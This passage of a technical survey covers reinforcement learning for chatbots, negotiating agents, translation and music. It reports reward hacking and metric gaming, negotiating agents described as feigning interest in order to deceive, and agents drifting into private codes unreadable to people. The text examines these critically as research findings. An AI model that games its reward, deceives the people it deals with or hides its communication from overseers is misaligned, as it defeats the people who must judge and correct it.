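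To train a scorer, the team showed Mechanical Turk workers parts of real conversations with four candidate replies each, and collected 199,678 ratings from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (excellent). The workers often gave high marks to generic replies that would suit any conversation. Such a reply may be acceptable once but becomes tiresome with repetition, and the workers rated each reply only once. The team therefore lowered some ratings by hand, so that the scorer would not give high scores to the same dull replies that likelihood training had favoured. For four components that produced mostly generic replies, every 5 became a 4, and any reply made up entirely of common function words lost a point.

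The scorer's predictions correlated with new ratings at 0.40. Workers rated about 8 per cent of the replies it chose as excellent, more than twice the share for simple rules, but rated about 46 per cent as poor or very poor.

The team also tried to predict the 1-to-5 rating that Alexa users could give at the end of a conversation, much as PARADISE had predicted callers' satisfaction. With only 4,340 rated conversations, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.19. One misheard sentence near the end could lower the rating of an otherwise good conversation, and users who left without giving a rating were missing from the data.

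In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018) reported three tests that randomly assigned Alexa users to different methods of choosing MILABOT's replies. Two of the methods used reinforcement learning. One applied REINFORCE to more than 5,000 recorded conversations, using the user's final rating as the reward and correcting for the fact that earlier versions of MILABOT had chosen the replies. The other learned from simulated conversations in which the crowd-trained scorer supplied a reward at every turn, so it could choose a weaker reply if it led to better ones later.

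| How MILABOT chose its reply | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed order of two components | 2.86 | | |
| Highest score from the crowd-trained scorer | 2.80 | | |
| The same scorer, adjusted to predict user ratings | 2.74 | | |
| REINFORCE on predicted user ratings | 2.84 | | |
| REINFORCE on actual user ratings | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| Simulated conversations, rewarded by the scorer | 3.15 | 2.92 | 3.06 |

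The margins of error were about 0.2 in the first test, 0.12 in the second and 0.18 in the third. On its own, the scorer did no better with users than a fixed rule, although crowd workers had clearly preferred its choices. With these margins, the tests could have missed a small benefit, but good ratings for single replies evidently did not guarantee a good conversation.

Serban and colleagues emphasised the score of 3.15, comparing it with an average of 2.92 for all teams in the semi-finals. They described its lead over the other methods in the first test as statistically significant. Based on the published margins, the lead over the fixed rule was 0.29, give or take about 0.30, which is borderline, and the 3.15 was the best of six results. In the second test, with about three times as many ratings per method, the order reversed. The team had made small changes to MILABOT between the tests,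 and the users in the second had more experience of rival chatbots and probably included fewer children. Weighted by the approximate number of ratings in each test, both reinforcement-learning methods averaged about 3.0 across the three tests.

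## Negotiating agents whose English drifted

Open conversation has no agreed measure of success, but when a negotiation ends in a deal, a program can compute the deal's value to each side. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook, 2017) used this value as the reward for agents that bargained in free text. The reward depended only on the deal, so in some experiments it rose while the agents' English deteriorated.

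### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Two players see the same five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) and divide them by exchanging typed messages. Each player has private values for the objects, adding up to 10 for the whole collection. When one player signals that they have a deal, both separately enter the split they think they agreed on. Both score zero if the entries differ or if they give up, which the game allows after ten turns.

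One published game had four books, two hats and a ball. The agent valued each hat at 5 and everything else at 0. The person playing against it valued each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. These are some of the possible outcomes:

| The agent gets | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the ball | 10 | 2 |
| Both hats | 10 | 6 |
| One hat | 5 | 8 |
| One hat and two books | 5 | 6 |
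| No deal | 0 | 0 |

The first and fourth splits are wasteful, because the agent could give up its books without losing a point. The second and third are Pareto optimal, meaning neither player can gain without the other losing.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 games played by pairs of Mechanical Turk workers, who earned a small bonus for a maximum score. The pairs reached a deal in 80 per cent of games and scored 6.0 on average. About 77 per cent of their deals were Pareto optimal.

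### Imitation, reward and planning

The first agent learned from these games by maximum likelihood. Given the objects and its own values, it predicted every word of the conversation, including the other player's, and then the final split. It wrote fluently but compromised too readily. "Deal" is often more probable than any particular alternative, as "I don't know" was for the likelihood-trained chatbots.

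Lewis and colleagues then trained a copy of this agent with REINFORCE in 4,086 simulated games against the original, which stayed fixed. The reward was the agent's score, with the running average of earlier scores as the baseline. Later words got more weight, and a word 20 places before the end counted about 36 per cent as much as the last one.

"Deal or No Deal?" also tests planning, which changes how an agent chooses its messages and needs no further training. At each turn, the agent samples ten candidate messages and simulates five continuations of the conversation from each. It sends the candidate with the highest average score, adjusted for the chance that the players record different splits. Suppose accepting an offer guarantees 5 points, while the five continuations of a counteroffer end in 10, 10, 10, 5 and 0. The counteroffer averages 7, so the agent sends it, even if "deal" is the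 more probable message.

The table gives average scores, counting failed negotiations as zero, with the other player's score in brackets.

| Agent | Against the likelihood agent | Deals | Against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 5.4 (5.5) | 87.9% | 4.7 (5.8) | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 (4.2) | 89.9% | 4.3 (5.0) | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 (5.1) | 92.9% | 5.2 (5.4) | 72.1% |
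| Both | 8.3 (4.2) | 94.4% | 4.6 (4.2) | 57.2% |

Reward training and planning both brought large gains against the likelihood agent, but reward training lowered the average score against people from 4.7 to 4.3. Planning without reward training was the only method that raised the average over all games with people. In the games with people that ended in a deal, the score rose from 6.2 to 6.4 with reward training and to 8.0 with reward training and planning together. Lewis and colleagues reported that agents trained by reinforcement learning outperformed the likelihood agent in negotiations with humans, but this is true only of the games that ended in a deal.

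The simulated partner explains much of the difference. The reward-trained and planning agents often rephrased the same demand at every turn. The likelihood agent tended to give in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Planning also failed to account for this, because the simulated continuations came from a network that compromised just as readily.

Lewis and colleagues also reported that their agents had "learnt to deceive". In the game with the two hats, the agent using both methods first offered the person only the ball, so it was asking for four books that were worthless to it. When the person refused, it gave up the books and the ball and kept the hats, for a full 10 points. The researchers found numerous examples of this feigned interest in worthless items, but they gave no count and did not compare its frequency with the likelihood agent's. A demand for "everything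 else" is also an obvious opening for an agent that ignores what it doesn't value, so the example is clearer evidence of an effective concession than of deceit.

### Why the score does not protect English

A message affects the reward only through the deal that follows it, so "I would like the two hats" and "hats hats to me" earn the same reward if they lead to the same split. Under REINFORCE, an accidental repetition can also become more likely just because it preceded a good deal.

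A fixed partner that learned English from people limits the drift, since it is likely to respond poorly to messages unlike those it learned from. If the partner is also learning, it can adapt to odd messages, and the two agents can settle on a usage that no person would recognise. Lewis and colleagues found that updating both agents led them away from human language, so they kept the partner fixed. They also made one maximum-likelihood update on the human games after every four reward updates.

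These measures largely worked in the experiments. Perplexity on people's messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and some of that increase may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. Few of the people who played against the agents seemed to realise they were talking to a machine. The agent with both reward training and planning still sometimes began a message with "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated its partners. In the human games, messages that began with agreement usually ended the negotiation, so the agent had probably learned to associate such openings with acceptance.

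### The "shut down" story of July 2017

Facebook described the drift and the remedies in a June 2017 post about the research. The drift became international news about six weeks later. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) quoted an exchange in which one agent wrote "i can i i everything else" and the other answered "balls have zero to me", repeating "to me" many times. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), a British newspaper asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

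Mike Lewis gave a different account to Snopes, a fact-checking website. In some early experiments, the researchers had rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal, and after thousands of conversations the agents were using words in ways people would not. The researchers wanted agents that could talk to people, so they stopped those experiments and changed the training. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," he said. The Independent later amended its article to make clear that fear was not a reason for the decision.

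The corrections also differed on the cause. The Register wrote that the researchers had fixed a software bug, whereas Lewis described a reward that did not include using good English. By his account, the program could have produced the same exchanges without a bug.

It is also unclear how far the agents' messages worked as a language. Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, suggested that repeating a word five times could mean wanting five of something. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) translated one message as a claim to three objects. The Independent reported that some of the garbled negotiations ended successfully. A deal does not show which words, if any, expressed quantities, and the published paper did not test this.

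Kahn's article was about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where posts about wanting private channels had led to similar headlines. He argued that these agents were probably imitating human messages and science fiction, since they were finished models that no longer learned from their conversations. The Facebook agents, by contrast, had drifted because training was still changing them.

### Separating the move from the wording

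In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) used the reward to train an agent's choice of moves but not its wording. They collected 6,682 conversations in which workers haggled over items advertised on Craigslist, a website for second-hand goods. Their agent has three parts. A set of rules reduces each message to a rough move, so that "How about $150?" becomes a proposal of 150. A network then chooses the next move, such as a counteroffer of 245. Finally, a search program finds a human sentence that made the same kind of move in a similar context and fills in the price.

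Reinforcement learning changes only the choice of move, so the agent, like the telephone systems of the 1990s, can choose a bad move but can't learn to write gibberish. He and colleagues compared this agent with ones that learned to choose every word. The reward was 1 for a deal at the agent's own target price and 0 for a deal halfway between the two sides' targets, and the agent lost a point if the two sides failed to agree. Workers bargained with each agent and rated from 1 to 5 how much it had behaved like a reasonable person. The price scores below appear to count only completed deals.

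| Agent | Human-likeness | Deals | Price score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 |
| Imitation, word by word | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 |
| Imitation, choosing moves | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 |
| Reward, word by word | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Reward, choosing moves | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 |
| Imitated moves, hand-written price rules | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 |

When the reward was applied to individual words, the agent's three most common sentences made up 81.6 per cent of everything it wrote. Agents trained the same way with rewards for a fair price or a long conversation used at most three different sentences. This was a harsh test of word-level training because He and colleagues left out the likelihood updates that Lewis and colleagues had mixed in.

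Separating the parts protected the wording, but training on the reward still did not teach the agent to negotiate well with people. The move-choosing agent would not compromise, since its simulated partner usually gave in after a few turns, and fewer than a quarter of its negotiations ended in a deal. With people, the other two rewards had the opposite of their intended effect. Compared with imitation alone, training for fairness widened the average gap between the two sides' price scores from 0.12 to 0.56, and training for longer conversations shortened them from 14.0 messages to 11.8. The hand-written rules, which split the difference when making a counteroffer, balanced price and agreement better than training on any of the rewards.

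### Latent actions

Writing rules for every kind of move is practical only in a narrow task. In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019), the network learns its own set of moves from human conversations. One part of the network chooses a code of ten symbols, each with 20 possible values, and a second part turns the code into a sentence. Maximum-likelihood training teaches both parts, and REINFORCE then changes only the part that chooses the code. These codes are called latent actions because nobody labels them in the data.

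Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the Facebook bargaining game against a simulated partner, and on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as finding a train. In MultiWOZ, the agent was rewarded for success, which meant making a recommendation and supplying all the information the user asked for. The last two columns are for MultiWOZ.

| Agent | Perplexity, bargaining | Score | Different replies | Success | BLEU |
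|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, before reward | 5.23 | 3.75 | 109 | 61.0% | 18.9 |
| Word by word, after reward | 8.23 | 7.61 | 5 | 79.1% | 1.4 |
| Latent actions, before reward | 5.35 | 2.65 | 58 | 57.4% | 19.1 |
| Latent actions, after reward | 6.14 | 7.27 | 202 | 79.2% | 12.8 |

The two kinds of agent earned similar rewards, but only the latent-action agents kept their language reasonably close to human usage. In the bargaining game, the word-by-word agent used just five different replies across all the test scenarios. In one game it wrote "I need the hat and ball" three times, until the simulated partner gave up a hat worth 6 of its 10 points. The word-by-word agent had received one likelihood update after every four reward updates, the ratio Lewis and colleagues used, so mixing in likelihood updates does not reliably prevent this kind of repetition.

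On MultiWOZ, the word-by-word agent learned to list train numbers, days and places in no sensible order, because the success measure depended on the information given and not on readability. The agent scored best without likelihood updates. Adding one after every 100 reward updates improved the language but limited the reward. Latent actions reduced this trade-off, but BLEU still fell by a third. Zhao and colleagues did not test either agent with human users, and the earlier negotiators' results are a reason to doubt that a high score against a simulated partner would carry over to people.

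### A relay from French to German

Negotiation has no reference text for what an agent meant to write, so it is hard to tell drift from a change of strategy. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, studied drift in a translation task that has reference texts. One agent translates a French photo caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. The first agent's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German caption. The reward does not directly measure the quality of the English, but every photograph also has a human-written English caption, so drift can be measured by using BLEU to compare the agent's English with that caption.

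Both agents began as ordinary translators trained on transcripts of talks. They then trained together, the first by REINFORCE and the second by maximum likelihood. Lee and colleagues tried adding two further terms to the reward:

R = log p(German | English) + β₁ log p(English) + β₂ log p(photograph | English)

The second term comes from a separate language model and favours fluent English. The third comes from a network that matches captions with pictures, and favours English that describes the photograph. For the figures below, the language model was trained on Wikipedia articles.

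| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None on captions | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With the picture term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With the language-model term | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With both terms | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When the agents were rewarded only for the German, English BLEU fell by more than half while the German improved. One English message ended with "table" six times in a row and left out "man", yet the second agent still produced the German for "old man". Another pair of agents came to use "punk" for "child". The first agent wrote "punk" 15 times in 35 captions where the human English had "child", although no training text linked the two words. This is much firmer evidence of a private code than the Facebook transcript, because the intended meaning is known and the substitution recurs.

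The language model could not detect every such change, because "a punk sitting on a rock" is fluent English. Training with it alone also made agents overuse common words and put stray quotation marks in their messages, since these are frequent in language model training text but rare in captions. Adding the picture term reduced both problems, and Lee and colleagues saw no swapped words like "punk" when they used the two terms together.

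Kahn, like some of the researchers quoted in 2017, attributed private codes to efficiency. The relay experiment is evidence against this as a general explanation, because the agents kept closer to English also produced better German. The unrestricted agents' messages were repetitive rather than concise, and Lee and colleagues had to cap message length because the first agent had no incentive to stop. Some drift may occur simply because nothing in the reward keeps the messages close to English.

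The picture term needs a photograph for each sentence, which few tasks have, while a KL penalty needs only the original model for comparison.

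## The penalty for moving away from the original model

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used a KL penalty in tuning a network that composed melodies. The network had learned by maximum likelihood from 30,000 songs, but its tunes wandered, and 63 per cent of their notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. The researchers wrote rewards based on a textbook of melodic composition, such as rewards for staying in key and repeating a short motif.

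They did not think these rules fully described a pleasant tune, so they wanted the reward to correct a few habits without erasing what the network had learned from songs. MIXER and similar systems also started from imitation, but Jaques and colleagues pointed out that reward training then overwrote the original model. The KL penalty counters this by lowering the reward as the network moves away from a frozen copy of the original.

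### The objective and its best policy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is the original model and π is the model in training, it is

KL(π, p) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / p(y))

where y runs over all possible outputs. The result is zero if the models agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the original gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training changes these to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. C then contributes 0.6 × log 6, or 1.08, A contributes −0.18, and B contributes nothing, for a total of 0.90. The largest contributions come from outputs that the tuned model produces often and the original produced rarely.

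Training maximises the expected reward minus the penalty:

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, p)

The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model. In practice, the program can draw an output, compute its probability under both models, and subtract β log(π(y) / p(y)) from its reward. With β = 0.1, the reward for an output that has become four times as probable falls by 0.14.

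The best policy follows from a short derivation. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [p(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

Let Z be the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs. Dividing by Z gives a proper set of probabilities, p\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes

J = β log Z − β KL(π, p\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals p\*. The best policy is therefore p\*, which is the original model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as updating a prior, the original model, on the evidence supplied by the reward.

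If A, B and C have the rewards used earlier to explain the baseline (0.2, 0.5 and 0.9) and β = 0.5, the multipliers are 1.49, 2.72 and 6.05. Multiplying 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by these gives 0.90, 0.82 and 0.60, and dividing each result by the total of 2.32 gives the second row of the table.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0 |
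| Best with β = 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Best with β = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| Best without a penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.30 |

### What the penalty preserves

Without a penalty, the best policy always produces the output with the highest reward, so a chatbot would answer a given greeting with the same reply every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even with a perfect reward.

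With the penalty, the best policy multiplies the original ratio between two outputs' probabilities by exp(reward difference / β), so outputs with equal rewards keep their original proportions. In Facebook's negotiating game, if "hats hats to me" and an ordinary request won the same deal, the first would stay as rare relative to the second as it was in the original model.

The formula takes the reward as given, so if C is a bad output that the reward overrates, its probability still rises from 0.10 to 0.26 or 0.94. A larger β limits both the damage and any improvement.

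The penalty protects best against outputs that were extremely rare under the original model. Suppose a garbled text was originally a million times less probable than a good one. With β = 0.1, its reward would have to be 1.38 higher for the two to become equally probable, which is impossible if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A fluent but false text that was only ten times less probable than the good one would need a reward just 0.23 higher. The false sentence "the cat sat on the dog" scored 0.76 higher on BLEU than a fair paraphrase of the reference. At this β, that difference would multiply the false sentence's probability relative to the paraphrase by about 2,000.

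### Melodies tuned with music rules

Jaques and colleagues trained three versions of the melody network with β = 0.5. Each version estimated the future reward of every possible next note with a neural network, rather than the table used in the telephone systems of the 1990s. The simplest version, Q-learning, added the original model's log-probability for each note to the reward. This discourages unlikely notes but omits the KL penalty's other term, −log π, which encourages variety. The other two versions, Ψ-learning and G-learning, used the full penalty. G-learning also mixed in the original model's probabilities each time it chose a note.

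The table shows how well 100,000 melodies from each model followed some of the rules. The first two figures should fall and the others should rise.

| Measure | Original | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetition | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the key note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
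| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

Repetition almost disappeared, but the melodies followed some other rules less often. Jaques and colleagues attributed this partly to the size of the rewards, because a melody lost 100 points for each excessively repeated note but earned only 3 for having a single highest note. Those 3 points came at the end of the melody, and training halved the value of a reward for every note of delay, so ten notes before the end they counted for about 0.003. Because of this discounting, the networks did not exactly optimise the whole-melody objective in the derivation.

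Mechanical Turk workers gave 192 ratings comparing pairs of melodies. They significantly preferred each of the three tuned models to the original (p < 0.001), and preferred Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning. The ratings for Q-learning and Ψ-learning did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that listeners benefited from the −log π term.

Jaques and colleagues also trained a network on the music rules alone. By the end of training, the original model gave that network's notes a typical probability of 0.026, or about 1 in 38, which is what each note would get if the original had no preference among its 38 options. The three penalised versions stayed closer to the original throughout three million training steps. The listeners did not hear the network trained on rules alone, so their ratings show that the rules and the penalty together improved the tunes, but not that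 the tunes would have been worse without the penalty.

### Molecules made of carbon

A second experiment used the same method to design molecules. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, such as CC(N)Cc1ccccc1 for amphetamine, so a network can generate it one symbol at a time. The reward combined four criteria: whether the string was valid, two measures of resemblance to a drug, and ease of synthesis.

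Tuning raised the share of valid strings from 30.3 to 35.8 per cent. The network also learned to generate simpler molecules with more carbon. These were easier to synthesise, and one measure of drug-likeness, based on how a substance divides between water and octanol, rose from 2.07 to 4.21. A broader index of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

During development, the network had also learned two shortcuts, writing "N" repeatedly or writing long chains of carbon, which scored unrealistically well on the water–octanol measure. Jaques and colleagues added penalties for strings that were too short or had too many carbons in a row. Carbon was already very common in the original model's output, so a KL penalty does little to counter a reward that favours it.

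### Learning from recorded chats

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the method to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They put more than 40 chat models on a website and recorded 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They then trained new models on these pairs, without holding further conversations during training.

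Instead of asking users for ratings, they computed the reward from seven signals in the text, with nearly equal weights:

- how positive the user's messages were, as estimated by a network trained to predict emojis;
- whether the user's mood improved during the chat;
- how many words the user typed;
- how long the conversation lasted;
- how often the user typed "ha";
- how similar the reply was in meaning to the user's message;
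- whether the chatbot asked a question.

Overestimated values are particularly harmful when a program learns from recordings, because its value network has little or no data on replies that were never sent. As with NJFun's value table, picking the highest estimates favours those that are too high by chance, and the program cannot try the replies to check them. The KL penalty reduces the problem by keeping the policy close to replies that are probable under a trained language model.

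The model trained without a penalty exploited the reward for questions. In the published sample, it asked one at every turn, always used the maximum of 30 tokens, and produced phrases such as "how do you work for you". Models with the penalty wrote more natural sentences and became noticeably cheerful and polite.

Ninety Mechanical Turk workers chatted with the models and gave 718 ratings. A follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), used about three times as many recordings, a revised reward and 80 new raters. In both studies, raters scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on 7-point scales, for a maximum total of 35. The last column gives a standardised measure of users' positive reactions, such as laughter and cheerful messages.

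| Model | Total, 2019 | Total, 2020 | Diversity, 2020 | Positive reactions, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no reward | not given | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Reward without penalty | 11.91 | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| Penalty, Q-learning | 13.98 | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| Penalty, Ψ-learning | 14.67 | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

In both studies, the penalised models did significantly better than the other reward-trained models. But in the 2020 study, people rated the original model higher still, by nearly four points, with margins of error under two points on each score. The 2019 paper mentioned only in a footnote that the quality ratings were no better than the original's. Users reacted more positively to the tuned models, so training improved part of what it rewarded, but the conversations became worse. This is metric gaming, although the penalty made it much less severe.

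Jaques and colleagues concluded that their rewards did not capture what makes a good conversation. They noted that the tuned models repeated themselves more, and suspected that training on a small set of recordings had led the models to a narrow range of replies. When they trained a separate model on each reward, the one rewarded for avoiding repetition had the best total, 15.48, about level with the original model. The model trained on users' explicit votes on replies scored 14.53, and the researchers thought that people had voted too rarely to provide a good training signal.

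### How the penalty differs from a likelihood loss

The news summarisers and several other systems kept their language readable by adding some maximum-likelihood training on human texts. A KL penalty has a similar purpose but needs no human text during reward training, because it compares the model's own output with the original model's probabilities. Korbak and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood also minimises a KL divergence, but in the opposite direction, from the human texts to the model.

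The direction of the KL divergence determines which mistakes are penalized heavily. Suppose the original model gives garbled texts a combined probability of one in a billion, and reward training raises this to 5 per cent while reducing every other text's probability by 5 per cent. The likelihood loss on each ordinary human text rises by only 0.05, because it doesn't measure what the model writes instead. The KL divergence rises to at least 0.84, because the tuned model now produces texts that the original almost never did.

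The penalty is less sensitive than the likelihood loss to reduced variety. If the tuned model stops producing texts that made up half of the original's output, and keeps the rest in the same proportions, the KL divergence is only 0.69, but the likelihood loss becomes infinite if any of the lost texts appears among the human examples. The penalty is therefore better suited to preventing gibberish, and the likelihood loss to preserving the full range of human wording. The likelihood loss can also improve a poor original model if the human examples are better than its own output, whereas the penalty discourages any change, including a good one.

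### Recipes that keep the penalty and recipes that drop it

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the penalty into RLHF in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adopting it from the melody and chat experiments. It remains the usual choice when the reward is a model of human judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained only to maximise such a reward may exploit the reward model's errors. The reward model is also most reliable on the original model's output, because that output resembles its training examples.

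In a small demonstration from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (2022), Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue film reviews positively. Without the penalty, the model easily earned high rewards, but its text became less natural, as measured by perplexity. The penalty may add less when developers can stop training early. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), researchers who compared models at the same KL distance from the original found that the penalty raised the score from the reward model but not the true reward.

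A fixed reference can also limit useful learning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests replacing the reference with the current model at intervals. If each round reaches its best policy, it multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). Five rounds at β = 0.5 would end at the same probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 as one round at β = 0.1. In practice, these resets worked better than keeping the original reference and lowering β to match. The proposed explanation is that a reset keeps the policy close to a region where the reward model has already proved accurate.

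Recipes for training models to reason have moved away from the penalty. GRPO originally included it with a fixed β. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source recipe, removes it on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning. DAPO also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, which leaves fewer errors in the reward for the model to exploit. It still clips each update, which limits the size of a single step but not how far the model moves in total.

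*UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in dropping the penalty, and the main experiments in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) set β to zero. *FG-ExPO* (2026) instead adjusts the penalty's strength during training according to how many answers the model gets right. Companies may train their products differently from these published research recipes.

Dropping the penalty has a drawback that a test of reasoning alone can miss. *APO* (2025) compares models that reason about images and text, trained with and without the penalty. The model without it learned faster and did better on reasoning at most stages of training, but did consistently worse on general tests. *APO* attributes the worse results to the model forgetting earlier knowledge as it moved away from the original. Checking the final answer during training shows whether a solution is right but doesn't measure the model's other abilities.

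## Translation systems trained on human ratings

Jaques and colleagues had collected few explicit votes on their chatbots' replies, and translation websites looked like a richer source of ratings. Facebook and eBay both showed users machine translations and invited them to rate the translations from one to five stars. A bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than a translator can write one, so a company could hope to collect ratings even where it had few human translations to train on.

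### One translation, one rating

*Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) describes a learning problem in which the system receives a sentence, outputs one translation and gets one score for it. The system receives neither a correct translation nor scores for other translations. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine.

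The baselines used by Google's translator and the self-critical captioner need scores for more than one output per input, so they can't be used when only one output is rated. Plain REINFORCE still works, with the running average of earlier ratings as its baseline.

In the first experiments, Sokolov and colleagues used BLEU scores instead of human ratings. They computed each score against a reference translation hidden from the system and gave the system only the score. Their system ranked candidate translations from an older, non-neural translator. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) extended the approach to neural networks. The idea was that a translator could adapt to one user's purpose and subject.

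### Simulated raters

A hidden BLEU score is perfectly consistent, unlike human ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) tested the effect of giving scores the faults of human ratings. They first trained German–English and Chinese–English systems by maximum likelihood on transcripts of talks. Each system then made one pass through about 165,000 sentences, producing one translation per sentence and receiving one score for it. The baseline was a learned prediction of the score, as in MIXER.

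Training on undistorted scores raised BLEU on new sentences by 1.82 points from 24.94 in German–English, and by 0.86 from 13.73 in Chinese–English. Maximum-likelihood training on human translations of the scored sentences added 1.48 and 1.18. The scores helped about as much as these reference translations, but the comparison favours the scores because the systems had already seen over 95 per cent of the scored sentences with their references during the first stage, and so had little more to learn from the references.

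Nguyen and colleagues then distorted the scores in three ways. The last column shows how each distortion affected the improvement in average BLEU of the translations sampled during training.

| Fault | How they simulated it | Effect on the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Rounding to a few levels | None with six or more levels; still at least one point with two |
| Noisy | Random error around the true score | About 30% lost at the noise level of real raters |
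| Skewed | Raising the score, between 0 and 1, to a power | Under 10% lost in most cases; up to 35% with the harshest raters |

The noise model was based on 7,200 translations, each rated out of 100 by several crowd workers. A single worker could easily give a translation that averaged 50 a score anywhere from 20 to 80. The translation systems performed as well with about a fifth of this variance as with none. The harshest simulated rater raised scores to the fourth power, which turns 0.3 into 0.008 and leaves almost no difference between a poor translation and a fair one.

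None of these raters would, on average, score a worse translation above a better one. Random errors cancel out over many ratings, and rounding and skewing preserve the order of the translations, except where they create ties. The experiment shows that such faults slow learning without misdirecting it, but it did not test ratings that depend on something other than the translation.

### Star ratings on eBay

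Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, worked with 148,000 real star ratings for 69,412 product titles that eBay had translated from English to Spanish. Users could hover over a title to see the original and then rate the translation. Half the titles had an average rating of five stars.

Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05), though the annotators also hardly agreed with one another (kappa 0.12). Three other annotators reviewed 2,000 of the users' ratings and, by majority vote, agreed with only 42.3 per cent, tending to accept the high ratings and reject the low ones. One title, for a pack of bean seeds in three colours, had one star from users and an average of 4.66 from the annotators. The researchers could not tell whether a user had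 rated the translation, the photograph, the product or the whole purchase.

The ratings covered only translations by eBay's existing system, so new translations produced during training had no ratings. The simplest method raised the probability of each old translation in proportion to its rating, relative to the others in the same small batch. BLEU fell from 28.38 to 28.19, and it was also 28.19 when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random. A second method trained a network on the ratings to score new translations, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with users' ratings. Training the translation system to maximize these scores raised the predicted rating by 1.49 points from 53.93, while BLEU barely changed and a measure of the edits needed to correct the output rose from 57.58 to 64.25. The network gave high scores to translations with serious faults, so this was metric gaming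 of a reward fitted to ratings that were mostly noise.

Kreutzer and colleagues also tried using feedback that users gave without being asked. A Spanish-speaking shopper types a query, eBay translates it into English and searches, and the shopper clicks on one of the translated titles. The researchers removed cases where the query translation or the search had probably failed, leaving 164,065 clicked titles paired with their queries. A shopper who searches for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) wants to see those words in the title, but the system had translated "lock" as "cerradura", another Spanish word for it. The researchers therefore rewarded each word separately, favouring words that matched the query.

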